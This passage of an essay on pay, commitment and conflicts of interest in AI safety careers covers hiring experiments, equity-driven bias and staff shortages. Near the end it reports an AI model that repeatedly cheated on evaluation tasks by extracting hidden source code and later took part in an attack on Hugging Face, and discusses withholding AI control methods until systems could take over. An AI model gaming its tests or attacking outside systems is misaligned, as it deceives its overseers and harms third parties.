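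On this point, well-known AI safety employers are closer to the Mexican case. A candidate for METR can read its evaluations and won't conclude from a $500,000 salary that the work is about making money. A candidate for a group founded last month has less information about it, and might take a very high salary as a sign that the group plans to sell its services to the companies it is supposed to test.

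The Ugandan women also differed little from one another in education and income, so higher expected earnings could bring in more people but not abler ones. In Mexico and Zambia, the more rewarding adverts attracted better-qualified people who had better alternatives. AI researchers' alternatives vary far more than those of any of these applicants, from an institute's fixed-term contract to stock worth millions, which should make the mechanism from Zambia stronger. A researcher with no other income who could earn $1.34 million a year at a company and takes the top of METR's range, $503,116, must value the work at least as much as a 2.7-fold rise in spending. Taking the job is therefore still good evidence of that person's commitment, despite METR's high salary, but someone whose best other offer is $250,000 could take METR's minimum of $285,548 without caring at all about AI risk. An employer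 that pays well and chooses the ablest applicants, who tend to have the best other offers, therefore also does much of the screening for commitment, provided that it can recognise ability.

Wealth weakens this reasoning. About 70% of the Zambian applicants were farmers in remote areas, so the able ones probably had better prospects than their neighbours but not much more savings. In AI, the people with the best offers have often already made money from earlier ones. If the researcher with the $1.34 million offer also had $1 million a year from investments, they would need to value the safety work only as much as a 1.6-fold rise in spending to accept the lower pay. The ablest applicants to a safety group may therefore include some who apply because they are rich and bored, so the employer can't treat ability as evidence of commitment the way the Zambian panels in effect did.

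Other differences limit how far the experiments can guide employers in AI safety. The Mexican salaries differed by a third, while the gap between a nonprofit and a company can be several hundred per cent. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, whereas most experienced AI researchers would have to leave one. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* notes that the Mexican study did not follow the recruits into their work, so we don't know whether the better-paid recruits performed better. Researchers in Zambia and Uganda could count household visits, but nobody can count the disasters that a good evaluation prevented, so a safety group may take years to discover that it hired the wrong people.

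That difficulty makes commitment more valuable in AI safety, because managers who can't measure results have to trust their staff to care about them. The more public-spirited of the Ugandan women did better work, and the same is probably true of researchers. But the experiments measured concern for one's community or the public, and many people who have that concern don't take AI risk seriously, so the experiments can't show whether well-paid or badly paid recruits would be more likely to do so.

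### The offers from Meta

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from rival companies for a new laboratory to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in an interview that summer that many of his staff had turned Meta down, and that some would not even talk to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

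Anthropic did not match Meta's offers. It sets pay by level and does not negotiate, and Amodei thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had happened to choose them. He believed that Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that money can't buy it.

Turning down a real offer is better evidence of commitment than accepting a modest salary, because it rules out people who had nowhere else to go, though not people who hardly need the money. Suppose a researcher earning $3 million a year refused $25 million. At η = 1.26, they would lose slightly less utility than someone whose pay falls from $100,000 to $50,000. With logarithmic utility, they would lose about three times as much. Nobody has measured how much people with such incomes gain from more money, so it's hard to say how large a sacrifice the refusal would be.

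Those who refused Meta may not have made a financial sacrifice. Anthropic's staff held shares or options, and the share price more than tripled between April 2026 and the company's listing that November, so some may have ended up richer than if they had accepted. They may also have preferred their colleagues, or doubted that Meta's laboratory would succeed. Amodei had an incentive to emphasise the mission over these other motives. Anthropic's mission also includes building frontier AI, so a safety researcher who thinks the company reckless would not take loyalty to it as proof of commitment to safety.

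Anthropic's refusal to match Meta's offers worked as a screen, since anyone who mainly wanted the largest sum was free to leave. Matching them would have rewarded the staff who got offers and given others a reason to seek them. But Anthropic could be strict because its ordinary pay was already enough to make people rich, so very few of its staff can have left because they couldn't pay the rent. A nonprofit that holds its salaries at $120,000 on the same principle will lose people who need a larger home as well as people who want a fortune.

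## Whether high pay distorts judgement

High pay may influence what people believe about a job, as well as whether they take it. Frontier AI companies pay largely in shares, which tend to rise when the company grows and may fall if it delays a model. An evaluator who holds shares therefore has a conflict of interest when judging whether a model is safe to release. Some people see this as a further reason to work somewhere that pays less. It might also be a reason to prefer someone like Ana for sensitive work, since she would miss the money less.

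### Shares and self-serving bias

An evaluator can sincerely make judgements that lean towards their own interests, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Both students read the same case file and privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, students on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher than those on the driver's side.

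The students were playing for about $10. A researcher with millions of dollars in shares may be much more biased than they were. But the experiment suggests that people can become biased just by taking a side. In that case, needing little money would not protect Ana much if she joined a company and came to think of its success as her own.

Wealth protects people from the financial part of the conflict only if they hold it outside the company. The table shows what four invented employees would lose if their employer's shares halved in value, assuming logarithmic utility. "Everything else" includes savings and future earnings.

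| Employee | Shares in the employer | Everything else | Loss in log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire | $2 million | $3 million | 0.22 |
| Recent hire with outside wealth | $2 million | $18 million | 0.05 |
| Early employee | $45 million | $5 million | 0.60 |
| Evaluator paid in cash | None | $5 million | 0 |

The early employee has the most to lose, even though an extra dollar matters least to them. At η = 1.26, they would lose about one and a half times as much utility as the recent hire without outside wealth. So Ana is a good choice for sensitive work if her money is in index funds, but not if she made it from the company's own shares.

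Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company. He was worried about his OpenAI shares, which he could not yet sell and which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He suspected most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. That could mean the shares don't affect their work, or that his colleagues don't notice the effect.

One proposal is to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash to avoid conflicts of interest. Critics reply that evaluators who own shares lose money by raising an alarm, which may make colleagues take the alarm more seriously. On this reasoning, a warning from someone who doesn't care about money would carry less weight. The best answer is that a company should act on the evidence about a model, and one that acts only when the evaluator loses money has a more serious problem than conflicts of interest.

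Paying evaluators in cash would not remove the conflict completely, because they might keep quiet to protect their salaries. If the company also paid them less than other staff, people interested in both safety and building more powerful models would have a reason to choose building models.

One researcher who joined Anthropic acknowledged that its shares created a conflict of interest but accepted them for the time being, wanting to be able to donate, fund independent projects, help family and perhaps raise children. The researcher planned to give up the shares if the conflict came to look worse, but holding them could bias the researcher's judgement of whether it had.

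### Promising to give the money away

To avoid being tempted by money, one applicant for AI safety jobs promised several people to donate whatever a frontier company paid beyond the salary of a lower-paid job. The applicant already lived well below their means and thought of the promise as a mere precaution. But the company job immediately became much less appealing, even though the company hadn't made an offer. The applicant had never noticed being attracted by the money, and could detect the attraction only by comparing how the job felt with and without the extra pay.

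This is only one person's report of a feeling, but the applicant had modest needs, so it is some evidence against the view that such people are unaffected by high pay. It doesn't show that money distorted the applicant's beliefs, since people can want a job for its pay and still judge accurately how much good it would do. However, the applicant was trying to choose the job that would most reduce the risk of human extinction, and extra personal income should have had no part in that choice.

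Abraham Rowe, who was leaving a job to start a charity, ran a similar test. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) describes job offers that paid far more than Rowe needed. When Rowe imagined the same jobs with no extra pay, or with no extra closeness to power, they lost all their appeal. So closeness to power was a temptation as well as money, and a promise to donate the surplus would not have removed it.

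The promise also leaves a financial conflict if the donor plans to give away shares. Suppose Ana joins Anthropic and pledges most of her shares to charities she loves. She no longer gains personally when those shares rise in price, but the charities do, and she may care more about them than about her own spending. She could reduce this conflict by selling the shares as soon as the rules allow and donating the cash, but not by keeping them to donate later.

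The applicant recommends the promise only to people considering jobs where money might lead them to do harm. In most jobs, giving away everything above a fixed income would remove a useful incentive to earn more, which a donor who wants to fund safety research has good reason to keep.

### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasts of AI progress. He quit in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. According to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried that June, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to lose all of his shares, which he valued at about $1.7 million. TIME puts their value at about $2 million.

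Kokotajlo has said that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If they were worth $1.7 million, the family would have had at most about $300,000 left. If it could also expect to earn another $3 million, losing the shares would have cut what it could spend over the rest of its life by about a third. His refusal therefore shows that he valued his freedom to criticise OpenAI more than a large sum, not that money mattered little to him.

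Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. A reader asked whether he could have done more good by signing and donating the money, which would have paid a researcher on METR's lowest salary for about six years. Another reader thought refusing was almost certainly better, because anyone who has signed such an agreement should probably not lead AI safety work, least of all on policy. On that view, signing would have reduced the value of everything Kokotajlo did afterwards, which matters under the earlier rule for choosing between direct work and donating.

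In the end, he did not have to choose. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any earned shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Quartz reported that OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

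These changes help people who have left, but those who stay still have their salaries, future shares and friendships to lose. That June, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter calling for better protection for whistleblowers. Several current OpenAI employees supported it anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation.

### Whether company staff become corrupted

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, draws a much stronger conclusion in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She tells people who joined a frontier company to influence it that they are deluded and should quit. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks this stopped working around the release of ChatGPT, once the product was valuable and companies were racing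 each other. In her view, one recruit can't steer a company of 1,000 people with duties to its investors, and is instead changed by it.

Elmore thinks the greatest harm is that people keep quiet. People outside the companies do so too, because they hope to work there or trust friends who do.

A commenter, Jason, added that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, though this can't be true of everyone. It can be true of some people, since a respected scientist can influence hundreds of colleagues, but a new recruit is unlikely to be in that position. For people who join anyway, Jason suggested living on far less than the salary, keeping friends outside the company and stating publicly what would make them leave.

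The first two precautions are easier for someone who needs little money. A frugal researcher who saves most of a company salary can afford to quit, whereas a colleague with a large mortgage may find reasons to stay. This is probably the best version of the claim that a low marginal utility of money protects judgement. Needing less money gives people more freedom to act on their doubts, though it may not make them more likely to have doubts.

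Several readers disagreed with Elmore. Owen Cotton-Barratt said the idea that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of people at the companies. He thought people who want jobs in AI policy have stronger reasons to guard their words. Another commenter, calebp, listed benefits of working at the companies, such as well-funded safety research, a say in how a company uses its models and the chance to alert governments to dangers.

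An outside group can test a finished model if the company allows it, but only staff can change how the company trains the next one. Jason also asked who would replace safety-minded staff if they all left. Elmore expected almost nothing to change, because she thinks they aren't helping. If she is wrong, a mass departure could leave the most dangerous decisions to people who worry less about safety.

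The simplest form of her claim is that working at these companies makes people blind to the danger. Some staff made statements in 2026 that count against this, and that one would not expect from people protecting a share price. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

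Bias might instead affect what people think they should do about the danger. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before its stock market listing. He had joined only that year, so he probably gave up most of any shares the company had promised him. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to win the race themselves. That belief may be correct, but it is also convenient for people whose shares will be worth more if they win.

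Mrinank Sharma, who had headed Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February. According to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026), he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. He didn't say that money was the reason.

Employees can also change what a company's leaders do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that Brockman withdrew his support in the autumn of 2026 after a backlash. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits pressure from OpenAI's own staff. Since strict rules could cost the company money, the staff who objected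 were probably arguing against their own financial interest. The episode is weaker evidence about whether staff could stop the release of a profitable but dangerous model.

Brockman's case also shows how hard it is to establish that money has corrupted someone. *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he disclosed an OpenAI stake worth almost US$30 billion (S$38 billion). Lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, argued that financial incentives might have compromised Brockman's independence. But Ben West, commenting on Rowe's essay, thought Brockman had wanted to make a profit from the start. West knew of few convincing cases of corruption. People who regretted helping to build more powerful models usually told him they had known they disagreed with the leadership but had thought leaving would be worse.

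calebp replied that a thoughtful person corrupted by money would have thoughtful reasons, so critics who demand obvious cases may miss most of them. That is a fair warning, but it also means that innocent people couldn't clear themselves by giving thoughtful reasons. It is safer to judge arguments on their merits, and to rely less on people with a large stake when nobody else can check what they say.

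### Bias outside the companies

People can deceive themselves even if they own no shares in an AI company. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, describes how he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his research and couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. A lower salary would not have prevented this. The same could happen to a safety researcher on a small stipend who has spent five years on a method that doesn't work.

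Bengio accepts that company staff have information and resources that others lack, but still urges those who put safety first to leave. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

Low-paid researchers may also hope for a company job later. Akash argues on LessWrong that many people entering AI safety want to work for a frontier company one day and correctly believe that a reputation for criticising the companies would rule this out. Good salaries are part of the attraction, along with prestige and the chance to influence the most important systems. A rich or frugal researcher can more easily do without the salary, but may want the prestige and influence as much as anyone.

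Nonprofits can have a conflict of interest even when their staff own no shares. In May 2026, before Anthropic's listing, Rowe wrote of hearing daily about the money its employees were expected to give away, and of knowing many people who spent more time trying to influence those employees than working out how to do good. A safety group that hopes for gifts of Anthropic shares has a reason to want the price to rise and to avoid offending the shares' owners. Someone who leaves Anthropic for such a group on a third of the pay could find that their new employer depends on the same share price.

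Rowe worried about future money and did not show that nonprofits were already changing their conclusions to suit donors. Rowe also thought that the new funding would probably do good overall, and that some of the unease might be nostalgia for a smaller and poorer movement. METR avoids the problem by refusing money from company staff, but a group that can't raise enough elsewhere may have to choose between accepting a conflict of interest and doing less work.

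Frazier and Bharat Chandar argue that expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", which leaves society without the knowledge to govern what AI companies build. Their argument is a reason to turn down those companies even if every expert who joined stayed honest, because the public would still have fewer people to check the companies' claims. It applies to rich and poor researchers alike, though those who can live on a university salary can act on it more easily.

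People outside the AI companies may be freer to call a model dangerous, but they may also be less able to tell whether it is, because they lack the companies' early access to new models.

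## What follows for who works where and how pay is set

Whether Ana should take a low-paid job depends a lot on how hard it is to fill. If thousands of people want the job, somebody good will fill it without her, but she may be the only way to fill one that has stood empty for months because nobody with the right skills will accept the pay. AI safety had both kinds of job in 2026.

### Where candidates are scarce

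Beginners are plentiful. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. MATS's largest intake so far was 120 fellows, in summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the previous three years' writing on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research group in London and Washington, describes its hiring task in a job advert, *Hiring Associate*, as finding the best 30 candidates among 15,000 applications.

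One more willing applicant adds little to a pool like that. If ability followed a bell curve and GovAI could measure it perfectly, the 30th best of 15,000 applicants would be about 0.01 standard deviations ahead of the 31st, and the average person chosen only about 0.3 ahead. Real selection is much cruder, so some of the people GovAI rejects are probably better than some it accepts. The exception is fellowships that admit fewer people than they have room for, as many do, because a fellow there takes nobody's place.

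Thousands of beginners wouldn't solve METR's problem, because someone would have to supervise them. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. AI is raising the bar further, because experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code, while junior ones often accept code that somebody has to rewrite later. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

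Job adverts show the same pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations that June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out jobs that employers fill through contacts without advertising, which are probably even more senior.

The hardest people to hire in AI safety are often not researchers. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey that Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours, in which employers struggled to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also lists research managers, heads of operations, information security experts and grantmakers. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers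 work on AI safety worldwide. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and promising projects go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them.

Pay may contribute to some of these shortages. According to the review, technical posts usually pay better than operations or fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and someone who leads a safety group often gets no more pay or status than a researcher, despite the extra risk. A person who could do either kind of work and doesn't mind the lower reward may therefore have a comparative advantage in operations, fieldbuilding or leadership. The evidence is thin, though, because the review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS, and found no solid data on whether the field lacks founders.

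An employer can also receive many applications and still not fill a post. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with career changers and people on the hiring side, describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single job. Another hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 qualified-looking candidates in a round. Yet posts stay open for months, partly because some employers would rather have a vacancy than risk a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

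Employers have some reason to be careful, since candidates with impressive CVs sometimes did badly in work trials. But their caution limits how much a candidate's willingness to accept low pay can help. One experienced professional offered to volunteer and still struggled to get into the field. If an employer doubts a candidate's judgement, or can't tell how useful 15 years in another industry are, an offer to work for free won't remove that doubt.

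The next-best hire may also be someone the employer has not heard of. 80,000 Hours runs a headhunting service with a database of more than 16,000 candidates. It ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, and roughly half the people employers eventually hired for such roles were never in the database (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*). A candidate who knows of no rival for a post may therefore still have one.

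Shortages also change over time. In 2018 effective altruists were telling each other to go into operations. Before that they had wanted AI strategy researchers, and earlier still web developers. A commenter at the time imagined someone better at research who takes an operations job because the need there is greater. A few years later a much better operations manager joins the movement, but by then the first person finds it hard to go back to research. So a shortage is a better reason to take a two-year job than to retrain.

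### Where pay is the obstacle

A hard-to-find candidate who needs little money has a special reason to take a job only if higher pay would otherwise have filled it and the employer can't pay more.

The case for accepting low pay doesn't fit METR well, because METR hardly needs anyone to accept less. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to Business Standard. That would pay all 35 of its staff the top advertised salary for four years. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more staff from AI companies might join without equity once there were clear rules for auditing those companies (金融界 carries the interview). If he is right, some of them are waiting for the job to become more secure or more influential, which is unrelated to how much money they need.

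Government jobs fit the description of low-paid, high-impact work much better. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, who says these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but don't compete in AI. In the United States, people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate are often paid twice the legal maximum for most federal workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

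Suppose a senior researcher has an offer of $1.34 million a year and, like Ben, values public-interest work as much as a tripling of spending. That researcher would accept about $447,000. METR can pay that, but CAISI's 2026 notice listed a maximum of $197,200, so CAISI would have to find someone who cares far more about the work or needs far less money.

Savings don't remove every obstacle to government work. Federal conflict-of-interest rules can require recruits to give up stock options and restricted stock units, which LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) describes as unappealing for a short appointment. The people who need a government salary least often became rich on AI shares, so these rules affect them most. Someone like Ana, if her money is in index funds, could start much more easily. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also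 lists slow hiring and the jobs' low prestige as obstacles, and savings can't fix either. It proposes using existing powers to raise technical salaries and creating a reserve of experts who would serve without interrupting their private careers. If the government did both, it would need fewer people like Ana.

At universities, an experienced researcher who accepts low pay helps more than a student who does. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, but Transformer quotes the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra as saying that "Academia is not hurting for students," so a rich student who accepts a stipend mostly displaces a poorer one. The field lacks supervisors, and an experienced researcher who accepts a professor's salary can supervise students.

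Advocacy groups can legally pay whatever they like, but some have trouble raising money. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and it avoids whole categories of projects because of how it has to position itself, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Ana could help such a group by working for low pay or by donating to it. She can't donate to CAISI.

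| Employer | Good candidates | Can money from outside raise the pay? | Case for a candidate who needs less money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Scarce among experienced technical staff | No, it usually takes new rules or a bigger budget | Strong |
| Universities | Students plentiful, supervisors scarce | Partly | Strong for supervisors, weak for students |
| Advocacy groups | Scarce among people with policy experience | Yes | Fair, but donating may do as much |
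| METR | Scarce | Base pay is already high | Only for people who can do without equity |
| Fellowships and junior posts | Plentiful | Yes | Weak |

### Four ways to fill the same post

Suppose the nonprofit that offers $120,000 pays nine employees that salary and has one vacancy. As before, Ana and Ben are equally able, and Ben would take the job for about $167,000. Ignoring cost, the nonprofit could get the work done in four ways.

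| Way | Extra cost per year | Who pays | When it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the post | The $380,000 she could have donated | Ana | Nobody can raise Ben's pay, or he wouldn't come anyway |
| The nonprofit raises everyone's pay to $167,000 | $467,000 | The nonprofit | It has several vacancies, or is losing staff |
| A donor tops up Ben's pay | $47,000 | The donor | It needs one particular person, and the donor will commit for years |
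| Ana keeps the company job and tops up Ben's pay | $47,000 | Ana | There is only one vacancy, and Ben is as good as she is |

On these figures, Ana should stay at the company and top up Ben's pay, which leaves her $333,000 to donate elsewhere. If she gives nothing beyond the top-up, her loss in log utility is 0.06 a year, compared with 0.64 if she does the job herself. Either Ana or Ben works at the company in both cases, so any harm done there is about the same.

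The answer changes if the nonprofit has two vacancies and few good applicants. In the earlier example of this, Ana and Ben would each add $700,000 a year compared with the next-best hire. If Ana funds Ben and donates the remaining $333,000, the total is $1,033,000. If she takes the second job and tops up Ben's pay out of her investment income, the total is $1.4 million, and she still has $373,000 a year to live on. So in a shortage like this, the person who needs little money should take a job and also help pay for a colleague.

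Ana's money also doesn't help if the employer can't or won't accept it. With some exceptions, American law forbids outsiders to supplement a federal employee's salary for government work, so neither Ana nor any other donor could top up Ben's pay at CAISI. METR won't accept money from staff at frontier AI companies. If Ana worked for one of those companies, paying part of an evaluator's salary would be a worse conflict of interest than donating to METR, because the person testing her employer's models would depend on her for part of their income.

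The 2018 advice to look for a donor came from someone who knew people who had done it. But a top-up would leave Ben dependent on the donor. If the donor loses interest after a year, Ben will have the expenses of someone earning $167,000 and a salary of $120,000. The donor should therefore commit the money in advance, about $140,000 for three years. In the United States, a donor can't normally deduct a gift to a named individual from taxable income, so giving the money to the nonprofit is cheaper. The nonprofit would then have to explain to nine other people why Ben earns more than they do.

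#### What one raise does to everyone else's pay

If the nonprofit insists on equal pay for equal work, hiring Ben for $167,000 means giving the other nine a raise of $47,000 each. Its wage bill goes up by $587,000, more than the company would pay him. Economists call an employer in this position a monopsonist. Each additional worker costs it more than that worker's own salary, so it may sensibly leave a post empty even if the person would be worth $500,000 to it.

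The raise can still be worth it. Ben adds $700,000 at the nonprofit with few good applicants, which covers the extra $467,000 and would cover the raise for up to 15 people on the same salary, including him. At the nonprofit with many good applicants he adds only $200,000, so a general raise isn't worth it for one hire, but it would be if it filled three such posts. These sums leave out the benefits of paying existing staff more, which makes them better off and less likely to leave, and of letting people apply who couldn't have afforded to before.

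Most employers look for something in between. In an earlier advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR said it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than its stated range. GovAI offers "some flexibility" in rare cases where pay would prevent someone from accepting. Such exceptions cost far less than a general raise, as long as they stay rare and the employer can defend them. If colleagues learn that a newcomer got more by asking, they have a reason to ask too. Those who took a large pay cut out of conviction may also wonder whether they needed to. Anthropic avoids this by refusing to negotiate pay.

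### Safety work that companies would do anyway

All four ways of filling the post assume that the work matters. One argument is that much safety work matters less than it seems because AI companies would soon have done it themselves. This argument has become more pressing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their models safe, since accidents damage their reputation and bring lawsuits and regulation. In a simple economic model, a company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn it no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If an outside group then does some of the commercially useful safety work for free, the company has less reason to pay for it and spends the money elsewhere, probably on more capable models. The world ends up with about as much safety as before.

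If Ana took a routine safety job at a frontier company for half the normal pay, she would do work the company would have paid for anyway and leave it with more money to speed up AI development. Being willing to accept low pay is therefore least useful, and may be slightly harmful, at the employers that can best afford to pay.

In a second version of the argument, safety effort depends on how worried people are. Incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work. That work reduces incidents, so the alarm fades and safety effort falls. Preventing small, visible failures may therefore only delay the effort that those failures would have provoked. The writer who set out both versions in 2026 concluded that companies should perhaps hold back some methods of controlling AI systems while the systems are still too weak to take over, so that warning signs stay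 visible. Once the systems could take over if unrestrained, the same methods would become essential.

That conclusion is hard to accept because it requires someone to know when the systems have become dangerous, the methods to work the first time anyone needs them, and governments to respond well to accidents that hurt people. The thermostat is slow, as the writer admits. In June 2026 METR tested an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it repeatedly cheated on difficult tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code. METR gave OpenAI its findings before the release. In July the model was involved in the Hugging Face attack (金融界 describes both events). OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid that, which suggests that companies don't do all the safety work that is in their commercial interest.

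The first version is more convincing, but it has limits too. Staff who care about preventing catastrophe may do the same job better than people who only want a model to score well on a safety test. Companies are also short of experienced researchers, so they can't always replace a missing safety project by spending more. And although OpenAI can test its own models, some results are valuable because they come from an independent outsider.

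The discount for work that companies would soon do anyway matters to Ana's choice only if she would otherwise fund a different kind of work. Suppose she would add $700,000 of value a year at the nonprofit with few good applicants, but the companies would soon have done part of that work. If that part exceeds about 46%, she adds less than the $380,000 she could donate. But if she donated to another group doing the same sort of work, her donations would lose value at the same rate, and the job would still be better. The companies' plans therefore mainly help in choosing which work to do or fund.

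Good candidates include research on how to verify that countries are following an AI treaty, campaigns for regulation, and ambitious alignment research that would be useful only for much more powerful systems. Companies may offset some of a campaign's effect by spending more on lobbying, but that at least costs them money. Few companies would pay for any of this work, which helps explain why the jobs tend to pay badly. But low pay doesn't prove that work is valuable, since companies won't pay for useless research either.

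### Pay policies

An early argument about pay concerned the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an online discussion in the early 2010s, a critic suggested that its salaries had once been about 40% of their current level, and that at the old rate it could employ two and a half times as many people. A staff member replied that he earned $48,000 for 60-hour weeks, or $15.38 an hour, and that most people had been on $36,000 when he joined. As an example, he said he couldn't afford a taxi to the eye doctor, so he spent an hour and a half on buses each way, time he could have spent on preventing human extinction.

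The critic's supporters answered that this showed only that low pay has drawbacks, which nobody denied, and not that the drawbacks outweighed the value of additional staff. Someone else noted that plenty of people work harder for less. Another participant thought staff shouldn't have to prove that a taxi, or anything else they spend money on, makes them more productive. An organisation can recruit only human beings, who want lives outside work and will accept somewhat less pay for a good cause but not vastly less. On this view, the right salary is whatever brings in the people the organisation needs.

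That view is now largely accepted. GovAI offers $120,000 to $136,000 for a hiring associate in Washington, a role that would suit someone one to three years into a first job. But some donors still prefer that staff give up some pay. In a discussion of why a grantmaking fund couldn't find staff, one participant suggested paying more, noting that even highly competitive nonprofit salaries are about a third of those in technology. A donor replied that charities paying fully competitive wages made them nervous, because people who could earn more elsewhere have less reason to mislead donors about the charity's value. The donor gave this concern a weight of only about 2%. The first participant agreed that nonprofit staff should give something up, but had suggested higher pay because the fund had struggled to hire for so long.

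Employers who want to attract people like Ben without wasting the goodwill of people like Ana can combine several policies.

The first is to publish a salary range. Ben can then see whether he could afford the job before he spends weeks applying, and applicants don't have to guess how little to ask for. A range works badly if the employer quietly prefers candidates who would accept the bottom of it. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that small organisations, which can't match technology companies' pay, look for people "whose motivation goes beyond compensation". They should judge motivation by what candidates have done, because the experiments with job adverts suggest that a willingness to accept less pay is weak evidence of it.

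Employers can let people waive part of their pay after they join. According to Luke Freeman's comment on ElliotJDavies's post, a few staff at Giving What We Can do this, always on their own initiative, and the organisation doesn't expect it of anyone. Patrick Gruban, who works in Germany, cut his salary for the rest of 2023 after reading the post. He estimated that saving the social security contributions would let him give several thousand more than if he had donated the money.

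A voluntary waiver is fairer than a general pay cut when money runs short. If the nonprofit cut all salaries by 20%, Ben would lose 0.22 in log utility and Ana 0.06, because most of her income comes from investments. ElliotJDavies notes that German workers often agree to similar cuts in a downturn to avoid layoffs. Such a deal suits a workforce whose members have roughly the same finances much better than a safety group whose members' finances differ as much as Ana's and Ben's.

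A sensible employer also budgets for the full salary, even when someone takes less. Giving What We Can does this so that it can afford a successor at the normal rate. When it estimates its own cost-effectiveness, it counts the full salary as a cost and the waived part as a donation. Suppose Ana waives half of a $120,000 salary and does $240,000 worth of good a year. If the nonprofit reports only the $60,000 it pays her, each dollar seems to do $4 of good. When she leaves and an equally productive successor takes the full salary, the figure falls to $2, and funders may think the nonprofit has become half as effective. Counting the full salary from the start keeps the figure at $2 throughout.

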